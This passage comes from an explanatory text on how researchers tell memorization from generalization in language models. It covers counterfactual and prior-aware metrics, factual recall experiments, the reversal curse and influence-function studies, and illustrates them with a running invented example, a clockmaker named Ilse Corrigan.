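Methods that avoid hundreds of training runs are either less precise or unable to assess single documents. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses only two models, each trained on a different random half of a dataset. The score for a text in the first half is its log-probability under the first model minus its log-probability under the second, averaged over the tokens of interest. The subtraction cancels out anything the two models learn equally well from their halves. If the first model gives a one-token surname a probability of 0.2 and the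 second gives it 0.001, the score is ln 200, or about 5.3.

Averaged over many random splits, this score equals the counterfactual effect of including the text when each text has a 50% chance of being included. A single split gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy. It also has the same problem with duplicates, because if Corrigan's page had 99 near-copies, about 50 of them would be in the other half.

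Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used the score to study fine-tuning, and one of their experiments shows why some documents matter more than others. They fine-tuned small Pythia models on invented files about job applicants. Each applicant had a portal number, which a hidden rule computed from details in the file. The researchers varied the difficulty of the rule and left the files unchanged. They then asked for the number, giving only the applicant's name and application ID, so that a model could answer correctly only from memory. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few passes, and when they performed best on new applicants, they had memorized almost none of the individual numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, they memorized more of the numbers. A single file mattered more under a hard rule because a model could learn an applicant's number only from that file, whereas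 every file helped to teach an easy rule.

Lesci and colleagues use a different method, which works on a model that somebody has already trained, as long as the developer saved copies of it during training. They take it from econometrics, where it is called difference-in-differences. An economist might use it to compare the change in employment in a region that adopted a policy with the change in a region that did not. Lesci and colleagues compare the change in a model's predictions of texts it trained on with the change in its predictions of held-out texts:

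memorization = (Y_after − Y_before for trained texts) − (Y_after − Y_before for held-out texts)

*Y* is the average log-probability of the texts, "before" is the copy of the model saved just before it trained on them, and "after" is any later copy. Suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −2.60 to −2.45 for the trained texts and from −2.62 to −2.50 for the held-out ones. The trained texts improved by 0.15 and the held-out texts by 0.12, so the estimate is 0.03. This assumes the trained texts would also have improved by 0.12 if the model had not trained on them.

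They applied this to the Pythia models, using samples of 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest, with 70 million weights, retained no measurable trace beyond the initial effect. Much of what the models first memorized had faded by the end of the first pass through the data. The texts used last in training left the strongest traces. Lesci and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the weights less towards the end and so overwrites less. The pattern in the largest model, with 12 billion weights, could be predicted from the pattern in a model with 410 million.

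These results describe a specific model and were obtained without retraining, but each estimate is an average over about a million sequences the model saw between two saved copies. Corrigan's page would be one of those sequences, so the average could not show whether the model had memorized it. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a single document without retraining, but Lesci and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind these functions don't hold for language models.

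### The prior-aware metric

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid extra models altogether. They take a training text, split it into a prefix *p* and a suffix *s*, and ask whether the model expects the suffix after that prefix in particular or after almost anything. A text counts as memorized if it meets two conditions:

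P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

*P*(*s*) is the average probability of the suffix after random prefixes from the training data, and *m* and *n* are thresholds the tester chooses. Suppose the model gives "marmalade" a probability of 0.4 after Corrigan's prefix and 0.00001 on average after random prefixes, a ratio of 40,000. A word like "the" might have a probability of 0.4 after some prefix and 0.04 on average, a ratio of 10.

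To check the metric, Tiwari and colleagues trained small models with and without each of 50 Wikipedia passages. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, and they recommend using it to rank texts, not to replace the counterfactual score. They then tested LLaMA and OPT, two families of open models, using 5,000 random prefixes to estimate *P*(*s*). In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition did not meet the second. They conclude that earlier tests may have greatly overstated memorization.

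The suffixes behind the 90% figure were four-token names, many of famous people and places. Four tokens is far below the 50-token minimum that Cooper gives for evidence of memorization, so a high failure rate is unsurprising. More strikingly, about 40% of 50-token suffixes failed even when the whole sequence occurred only once in the training data. However, these percentages depend on *n*, which Tiwari and colleagues set to the average ratio for texts they considered easy to predict. Unlike Cooper and colleagues' threshold, *n* does not guarantee a false-positive rate.

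The metric and counterfactual memorization also give different results for Corrigan's 99 near-copies. The marmalade sentence would still be likely after her opening words and unlikely after random ones, so its ratio would be high, while its counterfactual score would be almost zero. The ratio can identify endings that are common in many contexts, but it cannot show that a model depends on one document when other documents repeat both the prefix and the ending.

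### Memorized or merely predictable?

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that measures based on reciting text confuse memory with understanding. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words, and so needs to memorize less to recite it.

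Their measure, contextual memorization, compares a model trained on a text with the best prediction of that text that a model could have made without it:

contextual memorization = (L_best − L_with) / L_best

*L*_with is the loss on the text for a model trained on it. *L*_best is the lowest loss that a model trained without the text reaches at any point in training. If *L*_with is no lower than *L*_best, the score is zero. Ghosh and colleagues calculate counterfactual memorization in the same way, except that they replace *L*_best with the loss at the same stage of training.

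The counterfactual and contextual scores can differ a lot when a model overfits. Suppose a model trained without Corrigan's page reaches its lowest loss on the page, 0.9, after five passes, and the loss rises to 1.4 by the tenth. A model trained with the page has a loss of 0.6 at the tenth pass. The counterfactual score is (1.4 − 0.6) / 1.4 = 0.57, and the contextual score is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9 = 0.33. The contextual score can never exceed the counterfactual score, because the lowest loss cannot exceed the loss at any particular stage.

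Ghosh and colleagues tested the measures mainly on artificial languages, in which a set of grammar rules generates strings of digits or letters, so they could control how predictable each string was. In one experiment they compared three strings of different frequencies. The most frequent string came first under a test that counts a string as memorized once its loss falls below a fixed value, but last under the contextual and counterfactual measures. It shared more of its rules with other strings, so a model could predict it well without having seen it. Similarly, enlarging the training set increased memorization according to the fixed threshold but decreased it according to the other two measures, because the models had learned the language better.

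This is good evidence that a fixed threshold can count general learning as memorization. Ghosh and colleagues argue more broadly that, for real text, tests based on recitation overstate the threat to privacy. They took 10,000 strings that earlier research had classed as memorized by a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, and tested them on OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different dataset. OLMo guessed at least 90% of the tokens in 52.4% of the strings, and did at least as well as Pythia on 38.5%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that such strings are predictable from context.

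Some of them clearly are, such as a list of consecutive dates. But both models also reproduced a passage from the Bible and a 64-character checksum that web developers copy into their pages to verify a piece of software. A model can't work out a checksum from its knowledge of language, so both datasets probably contained it, since both consist largely of text from the web. OLMo was trained on different data, but that data may still have included these strings, so the comparison has the same weakness as leaving out one page that has 99 near-copies.

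The privacy argument has other gaps. Ghosh and colleagues report that the strings contain no sensitive personal information, yet one of their examples is a copyright notice with a software developer's name and email address. They also note that sensitive information is rare and usually harder to predict than other text, so an average over 10,000 mostly ordinary strings is weak evidence about it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that stopping fine-tuning before a model overfits prevents much memorization but helps least with rare details of this kind.

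Ghosh and colleagues' measure has a different purpose from counterfactual memorization, so they do not argue that it is better. It is useful for studying how much a model has learned beyond its individual training texts, but less useful for judging what a model might reveal. If 99 directories list Corrigan's phone number, her own page could have a contextual score of zero even though the model gives her number to anyone who asks.

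## When does a model know a fact rather than a sentence?

A language model can recite Ilse Corrigan's page word for word and still fail to say where she works, and it can name her town without being able to reproduce a line of the page. A correct answer is evidence of factual recall only if the tester has ruled out other ways the model could have produced it.

### What a test of factual recall needs

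To test whether a model knows a fact rather than a sentence, the question must be worded differently from every text in the training data. Nobody can be sure of that for a model trained on the web. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" A model might answer it from a biography of Lincoln, or because the same question and answer appeared in its training data. Deleting the question and retraining would not show which explanation is right, since the data could also contain the question in French or in bad grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li invented people so that they controlled every sentence in which a fact appeared.

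The prompt must not contain the answer, which rules out open-book and multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice question tests only whether the model can recognize the answer.

The tester also needs to know how well a model could do by guessing. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people and calculated the loss of an ideal model that knew how common each answer was but nothing about any individual. That loss is the entropy of the answers:

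H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of people for whom the answer is *v*. If half of the people live in Cairo, a quarter in Shanghai and a quarter in Rotterdam, *H* is about 1.04. A model that always answers "Cairo" is right half the time without having learned where any individual lives. Only a loss below 1.04 shows that a model has learned something about particular people.

In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, the loss first fell quickly to the baseline, stayed there for a period almost proportional to the number of people, and only then fell further. A tester without the baseline could have mistaken the first fall for factual learning. The tester could not have relied on the models' confidence instead, because as soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data.

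Finally, the model should not be able to work out the answer from other things it has learned. Zucchet and colleagues drew each person's details at random, so that no detail implied another. Allen-Zhu and Li did the same, except that a person's place of work depended on the employer, so a model that had learned only that someone worked at Meta could infer Menlo Park. Details in realistic text are rarely independent, so a tester can give the questions to a capable model that has never seen the source and discard those it answers correctly.

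### FictionalQA: learning from invented news

Kirchenbauer and colleagues built FictionalQA to apply these precautions to text that resembles the web. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events, such as the arrival of AI-driven ice cream carts, and write a fact sheet for each, listing its people, places, dates and causes. GPT-4o wrote 15 documents from each fact sheet in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. It also wrote 7,500 questions about the 1,500 documents and tried to answer each question twice, first without the document and then with it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues discarded duplicates and every question that GPT-4o had answered correctly without the document, leaving 3,036 questions.

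Kirchenbauer and colleagues continued training Llama and Gemma models that had up to about 8 billion weights and had not yet been tuned as assistants. The invented documents made up 5% of each training batch, and ordinary web text made up the rest. When they tried shares of 50% and 100%, the models memorized the documents word for word without getting any better at related texts. The models never trained on the questions. At intervals, the researchers gave them the questions with four possible answers and recorded which answer each model assigned the highest probability.

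Training on the documents raised the scores, especially for larger models, but training on web text alone did not. Varied documents helped most. Models trained on the fact sheets instead memorized their training text fastest, with a loss close to zero, but gained least on the questions.

Several things varied at once in this comparison. The models trained on either about 66 fact sheets or about 1,000 documents, and in both cases the text filled 5% of each batch, so the models saw each fact sheet far more often than each document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of having few texts from that of having little variety.

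A more serious complication appeared when they trained on documents covering two-thirds of the events and held back the rest. These are Llama 3.1 8B's scores.

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events held back | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on the held-back events, which work like matched controls, as on the events it had read about. The difference was half a percentage point, which is within the range of chance for about 3,000 questions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models learned mainly general patterns in the invented documents, not individual facts.

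Some of the improvement came from flaws in the answer choices, which a program had picked from the answers to other questions. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was a choice in almost a third of the questions, and the model often chose it before training. Among the questions the model learned to answer, it had previously chosen that phrase in 26% of those about trained events and 30% of those about held-back events. One question about who had discovered something had only one person's name among its choices. Another had both "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity" as choices. A 2026 revision of the dataset includes new choices written for each question, but the published scores come from the old ones.

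The higher scores are therefore weak evidence of factual recall, even though the questions passed the check against guessing. Similarly, models trained on fact sheets may have scored lower because they learned fewer facts, or because a list taught them less about how GPT-4o writes stories and answers.

### Why varied wording helps

Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier experiments isolate the effect of variety much better. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving six details in six sentences. One gives Anya Briar Forger's date of birth, home town, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. The fine-tuning taught the models the form of the questions, but they could learn the answers for the other half only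 from the biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording, details in the same order | 41% |
| One set of sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording and order | 96.6% |

The models trained on single biographies had memorized them, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. More repetition did not help. A model with 682 million weights still failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

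To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When each person had only one biography, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked "Meta Platforms" to all the preceding text, including the birthday, town and university, which a question giving only Anya's name does not supply. When each person had five varied biographies, the classifier could read all six details with almost perfect accuracy immediately after the person's name.

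If the wording and order keep changing, the person's name is the only reliable clue to the employer, so training tends to link the two. The scores for individual details support this explanation. In the single biographies, the date of birth always came straight after the name, and the models answered 33% of questions about it correctly, a far higher share than for the other details.

On this evidence, Corrigan's page looks like a poor source of facts because it has only one wording and one order. But when Allen-Zhu and Li added varied biographies of some people, the model also answered more questions about people who had only one biography. Mixing questions and answers into the first stage of training had a similar effect, raising accuracy to 86.6% with one biography per person. Real training data contains both varied descriptions and questions with answers, which may explain why commercial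 models do not fail as badly as the ones in this experiment.

### Facts learned by rote first

Allen-Zhu and Li warn that fine-tuning is often too late to make a memorized fact available. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that a little fine-tuning was enough under some conditions. They made a model with 1.5 billion weights memorize invented facts written with almost no language. For example, they trained it to store the fact that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross by showing it the two names with a meaningless token between them. The model made 20 passes through 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author. It then answered 36% of ordinary questions correctly.

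Next, they fine-tuned it for one pass on 50 of the facts for each relation, using a single ordinary wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on ten other wordings rose to 76%. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the fine-tuning was in English.

More thorough memorization made the second stage work better. For facts about authors, three passes of rote learning led to 35% accuracy on new wordings after fine-tuning, six passes to 89%, and ten to 98%. After ten or more passes, fine-tuning on only one of the 100 facts, repeated eight times, gave about 75% accuracy.

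These results contradict the idea that learning a fact by rote makes it unusable later, but they are compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation. In Wu and colleagues' data, only the meaningless token separated the two names, so the model had nothing else to link the answer to, whereas Anya's employer came after four other details. Wu and colleagues also started from a model that had already learned from ordinary text what a mother or an author is, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models were trained only on biographies. Whether a model can use a fact later seems to depend on which cue it has linked to the fact. If the cue is the right one, a model that fails a question might answer it after fine-tuning on only a few examples.

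### Rare facts

A fact that appears on many web pages usually appears in many wordings too, so frequency should help recall. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured the relationship between frequency and recall in models whose training data was public. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

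Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to check whether rare questions are harder, and found that people did best on them. Those people had the relevant text in front of them, so the check shows that the rare questions were not harder to understand, but it is only weak evidence about how hard the facts are to remember.

A second experiment gives better evidence that frequency itself matters. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then trained another without the documents they had counted for a sample of questions, about 30% of the data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many counted documents, while both models did poorly on questions with few. Removing all the counted documents for a fact at once also avoids the problem that Corrigan's 99 near-copies caused for counterfactual memorization. The method still misses pages that state the fact without using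 both names, and it counts pages that mention both names without stating the fact. In a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

Kandpal and colleagues attributed poor results on rare facts to a failure to learn them, and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion weights to do well. In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored most of the rare facts in their Wikipedia test but often could not recall them. Gemini 3 Pro could complete the original passage for 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without first reasoning in writing, it could answer questions about 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Failed recall of stored facts accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Even with written reasoning,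 the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of all the facts. Storage was still a major limit for small models. The Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion.

Like the models that memorized single biographies, these models can continue a passage more reliably than they can answer a question about it, though the difference is much smaller. Kandpal and colleagues' explanation may still hold for facts outside Wikipedia, such as Corrigan's town.

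### Recognizing an answer and producing it

A model that cannot produce a fact may still recognize it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured both abilities during training. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each. At every stage, they asked the models to name the cure, to say whether the right drug was the cure, and to say whether a wrong one was. They needed both yes-or-no questions because a model that always answered yes would get every question about the right drug correct. Guessing averages 50% across the two.

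All eight models learned to recognize the invented facts before they could produce them. For a time, some could judge an answer far better than chance but almost never gave it unprompted. The training loss fell steadily through this period, so it did not reveal the difference. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off.

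Changing a fact also affected the two abilities differently. Davidson and colleagues replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. The models then produced only the new answer, but accepted both as correct. If Corrigan moved away and a developer trained a model on her new address, the model might give the new town when asked where she works, but still accept Port Ansley as correct. The new sentences would not indicate that the old ones were out of date.

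Released models show a similar gap. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model would accept the right score and reject the wrong one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), assuming its two judgements are independent, compared with 50% for giving the correct score when asked directly.

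Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning did not make models better at producing scores, share prices or lottery numbers, but Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered many Wikipedia facts. These results may differ because Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning off completely for one set of answers, while Davidson and colleagues varied how much models reasoned. The kind of fact may matter too. A model that writes down what it recalls about a band might arrive at the name of the club where the band first played, but it could write little about a basketball game that would lead it to the score.

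### Forward and reversed questions

Recall can also depend on which half of the fact is in the question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. When it had learned a fact with the name first and was prompted with the description, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

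Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and the description in the same order. Varying only the wording did not help, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result that reordering sentences helped more than rewording them.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name from each pair it had produced and asked for the celebrity, it succeeded 33% of the time. They suspected that text about famous people usually mentions the celebrity first, but could not check GPT-4's training data.

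GPT-4 easily reverses a fact when the prompt contains it, so the failure is not a lack of logic. Wu and colleagues' small model answered all of its reversed questions correctly when the prompt contained the original fact, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. When they made the model memorize facts about mothers by rote, then trained it on reversed versions of some of them, it correctly answered 26% of the reversed questions about the rest.

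The likely cause is the direction of training. A model that only predicts the next token predicts later text from earlier text, so if the name always comes before the description, the model never has to predict the name from the description. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. They trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

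Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tested the explanation more directly in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) by training models to fill in gaps in sentences. On a set of invented celebrities, two versions of this method reached 86.4% and 45.0% on reversed questions, while ordinary training scored close to zero. When the gap never replaced the first name, both versions fell to 0%.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined whether the successful models had stored one fact usable in either direction. The internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell such a pair from other pairs of facts. This suggests that the models had stored two separate entries, though the researchers note that their classifier could have missed a more complicated link between them.

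Current models do much better on reversed questions about Wikipedia facts. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source, and 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning in writing reduced the gap from about 9 points to 2. With multiple-choice questions, the reversed versions were easier than the direct ones for most of the 13 models and harder for none. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store the association in both directions and that the failures are only in recall. That may be true of Wikipedia facts because other web pages state them in the opposite order, which was not the case for the facts Berglund and colleagues invented.

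Corrigan's page gives her name before her town. If no other page reverses that order, a model that can answer "Where does Ilse Corrigan work?" may be unable to answer "Who repairs clocks in Port Ansley?" Anyone checking what personal facts the model could reveal about her would have to ask both questions.

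## How can a learned procedure be told from remembered answers?

A model that correctly diagnoses a stopped cuckoo clock may have learned how to repair clocks, or it may be repeating a forum post from its training data about the same fault in the same clock. The diagnosis is evidence of skill only if the training data did not include that case.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can now reliably separate standard reasoning tests from the trillions of tokens that leading models train on. A model that scores high on a published test may have learned the skill, memorized the answers, or done some of each.

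### Changing a familiar problem

A tester can alter a problem so that a remembered answer is no longer correct. One of Ruis and colleagues' problems is to calculate (7 − 4) × 7, and the table shows some ways to change it.

| What changes | Problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (7 − 4) × 7 | 21 |
| Names and wording | Ilse Corrigan has 7 clocks and sells 4. Each of the others needs 7 new screws. How many screws does she need? | 21 |
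| Numbers | (812,407 − 390,155) × 604,218 | 255,132,258,936 |
| Rules | (7 − 4) × 7 in base 8, where "10" means eight | 25 |

Changing only a problem's names and wording is the weakest test, because the answer stays the same. A model that can give the answer only after the original string fails. But a model that has learned the answer as a fact could still pass, since factual recall works across different wordings.

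When the numbers in the problem change, the remembered answer "21" is wrong. There are more than 10¹⁷ problems of this form with six-digit numbers, so even a training set of many trillions of tokens could contain only a tiny share of the answers. But long multiplication is harder than 3 × 7, and a model that knows the method may still get a digit wrong. Small numbers keep the difficulty the same, but the new answer may also be on the web. The test works best on unusual problems, where switching to new numbers of a similar size gives a problem that is probably new and no harder.

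Changing the rules is an even harder test. A model that gives the base-10 answer "21" to a problem in base 8 has either repeated a stored answer or applied the ordinary procedure without adjusting it. In the second case, it has a real skill, but a narrower one than the tester hoped.

A model can also rely on memory for some problems and on a procedure for others. Suppose it answers 90% of the questions in a published exam, but only 40% of altered versions that are equally hard. If *r* is the share of the original answers that it remembers, and *s* is the share of problems that it can work out, then

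original score = r + (1 − r)s

altered score = s

This gives *r* = (0.90 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.83. The model remembers roughly five-sixths of the published answers but can solve 40% of the problems without them. The calculation assumes the model would be equally good at working out the problems whose answers it remembers and those whose answers it doesn't.

### How easily do code models break?

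In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) used the mildest kind of alteration to test eight open code models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of problems. The tasks included writing a program from a description, repairing a bug and spotting a security flaw.

They reasoned that a model relying on a memorized example will do well until the prompt differs too much from that example, and will then fail abruptly. A model that has learned the underlying pattern should get worse gradually. To illustrate this, they asked GPT-4o to complete a Shakespeare poem and a BBC text too recent to be in its training data. As they introduced more errors into the prompts, its performance fell sharply on the poem and gradually on the BBC text.

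For the main experiment, they made five increasingly altered versions of each problem. They paraphrased problems written in English, and in problems made of code they replaced variable names with random ones. Neither change should matter to a programmer. They then measured the largest drop in performance between one version and the next:

sensitivity = max (performance at level k − performance at level k + 1)

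Suppose one model scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.40 as the alterations increase, and another scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Both lose 0.50 overall, but the first has a sensitivity of 0.42 and the second 0.10.

| Task | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Summarizing code | below 0.3 |
| Writing code | 0.2–0.4 |
| Writing tests for code | 0.4–0.7 |
| Repairing bugs in the Defects4J benchmark | 0.2–0.4 |
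| Repairing bugs in other benchmarks | 0.5–0.8 |
| Finding security flaws in the CVEFixes benchmark | below 0.1 |
| Finding security flaws in other benchmarks | 0.4–0.8 |

The clearest sign of memorization came from StarCoder, a model whose sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming exercises. Other models scored much lower on APPS, and StarCoder scored much lower on the other code-writing benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues say StarCoder's training data included APPS, which fits their interpretation. But they say it also included CodeContest, another of the code-writing benchmarks, and StarCoder showed no comparable peak there, so training on a benchmark evidently doesn't always make a model sensitive to its wording.

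Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also be highly sensitive to changes in wording because it only half understands a problem, even if it has never seen the problem before. They could not separate these explanations because they did not know the models' full training data.

Low sensitivity is ambiguous too. Many researchers had suspected that models had memorized Defects4J and CVEFixes, and Djiré and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the models generalize instead. But they also suggest that a model may have seen so many copies of an example that small changes to it barely affect the model's performance. In tests for security flaws, a model without any skill could also have a sensitivity of zero, because if it called every program vulnerable, it would perform equally well on every altered version.

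None of these alterations changed the correct answer. Djiré and colleagues did not test changes to what a program does, which they left for future work. Their results show how much a model depends on familiar wording, but are weaker evidence about whether it could solve a problem with a different answer.

### Estimating the influence of a document

Even a good test with altered questions does not show what taught the model the procedure. To study this, Ruis and colleagues estimated which training documents had made a model's answers more probable. Those documents should often contain the answers if the model was looking them up, but if it had learned a procedure, they should show how to solve that kind of problem, and the same documents should matter whatever the numbers in the question.

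Influence functions estimate, from a single trained model, how removing a document and retraining would change an answer's probability. They start from the average loss over all *N* training documents:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and *L*(*x*ᵢ, θ) is the loss on document *x*ᵢ. The goal of training is to find weights θ* that make *J* as small as possible. At θ*, any small change to the weights that improved the prediction of some documents would worsen the prediction of others by as much.

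Now suppose that one document, *x*, counts slightly more than before. This adds ε*L*(*x*, θ) to the average loss, where ε is a small number, and the best weights shift a little towards predicting *x*. The rate at which they shift is

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

The gradient, ∇*L*, has one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss on *x* rises as that weight increases. The minus sign means that the weights move to reduce this loss. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift small in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving far there would worsen the model's predictions of other documents.

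The last step is to find out what the shift does to the answer. If *f* is the log-probability of the answer, the influence of the document is

I(x) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

For a model with a single weight, this is ordinary multiplication. Suppose that increasing the weight lowers the loss on Corrigan's page at a rate of 2, so ∇*L* = −2, and raises the log-probability of the answer at a rate of 1, so ∇*f* = 1. If *H* is 4, the influence is −1 × ¼ × (−2) = 0.5. If moving the weight raised the loss on the other documents more sharply, so that *H* was 40, the influence would be 0.05.

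By this estimate, a document with a score of 1 raised the answer's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. A score of 0.5 multiplies it by about 1.65, and a negative score means the document made the answer less probable. To compare answers of different lengths, Ruis and colleagues divide each score by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the whole answer. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a −log *p* of 4.6, so a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.11.

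The calculation is impossible to do exactly for a large model, because with 7 billion weights the Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Ruis and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent of one another, and they leave out the attention weights.

Ruis and colleagues partly answer Lesci and colleagues' warning that the assumptions behind influence functions fail for language models. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 8,000 reading comprehension examples, some of which required arithmetic. Then they removed 2,000 examples and fine-tuned the original model again. Its accuracy was 57% when they removed examples at random and 38% when they removed those with the highest influence. When they chose the examples with a simpler method that ignores the Hessian, the effect was nearly as large, with accuracy at 43%. The scores therefore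 identify examples that matter in fine-tuning. Nobody ran the same check on pretraining, where it would take far more compute.

### What Ruis and colleagues found

Ruis and colleagues studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's highest mountain is, and 40 mathematical questions that needed several steps. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic and calculated the slopes of lines. The larger one calculated the same slopes and solved simple equations. The researchers chose kinds of problem that each model got right at least 80% of the time, so that they would be studying a procedure the model could carry out.

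Ranking all the pretraining documents for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents, containing about 2.5 billion tokens, drawn evenly from the whole course of training. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%, for the answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
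|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

A reasoning answer counted as found even if its steps were in separate documents, and all the reasoning answers found were split up in this way. For (7 − 4) × 7, one document could contain 7 − 4 = 3 and another 3 × 7 = 21. The factual figure is lower for the larger model, probably because its questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

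The contrast is most informative for arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the sample and, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, found documents outside the top 500 that answered at least one step. The answers were available but had little influence. For slopes and equations, the same search found the answers to only three steps. An answer missing from the sample cannot rank highly, so its absence from the top 500 is weak evidence about how the models solved those problems.

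For slopes, there is better evidence in what the influential documents did contain. The slope of a line through two points is

m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

Documents giving this method, as an equation or as code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a short JavaScript program for finding the equation of any line. It contained none of the answers, but a model that had learned its method could calculate all of them.

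Documents also tended to have similar influence on different questions of the same type. A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with another with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues found this correlation in three of the four combinations of model and task, and it was strongest for slopes with the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, as expected if each fact depends on its own documents. To test whether similar wording was the cause, they repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. Some of the correlation between the real mathematical questions still seemed to come from the way the models laid out their steps.

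Individual documents also had less influence, relative to −log *p*, on reasoning answers than on most factual ones. This suggests that the models drew on many documents for a procedure and on fewer, more specific ones for a fact. However, for the larger model, the total influence on reasoning questions was slightly more concentrated in the top-ranked documents than for factual questions. Ruis and colleagues suggest that this may be noise, or that a model needs to see a fact many times to memorize it.

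They acknowledge that the models might instead have relied on answers in rare documents that the sample missed. But that would not explain why documents showing the method ranked so highly, or why the same ones mattered for different numbers. It also seems unlikely that a model would need rare documents to find the answer to a problem as common as 3 × 7.

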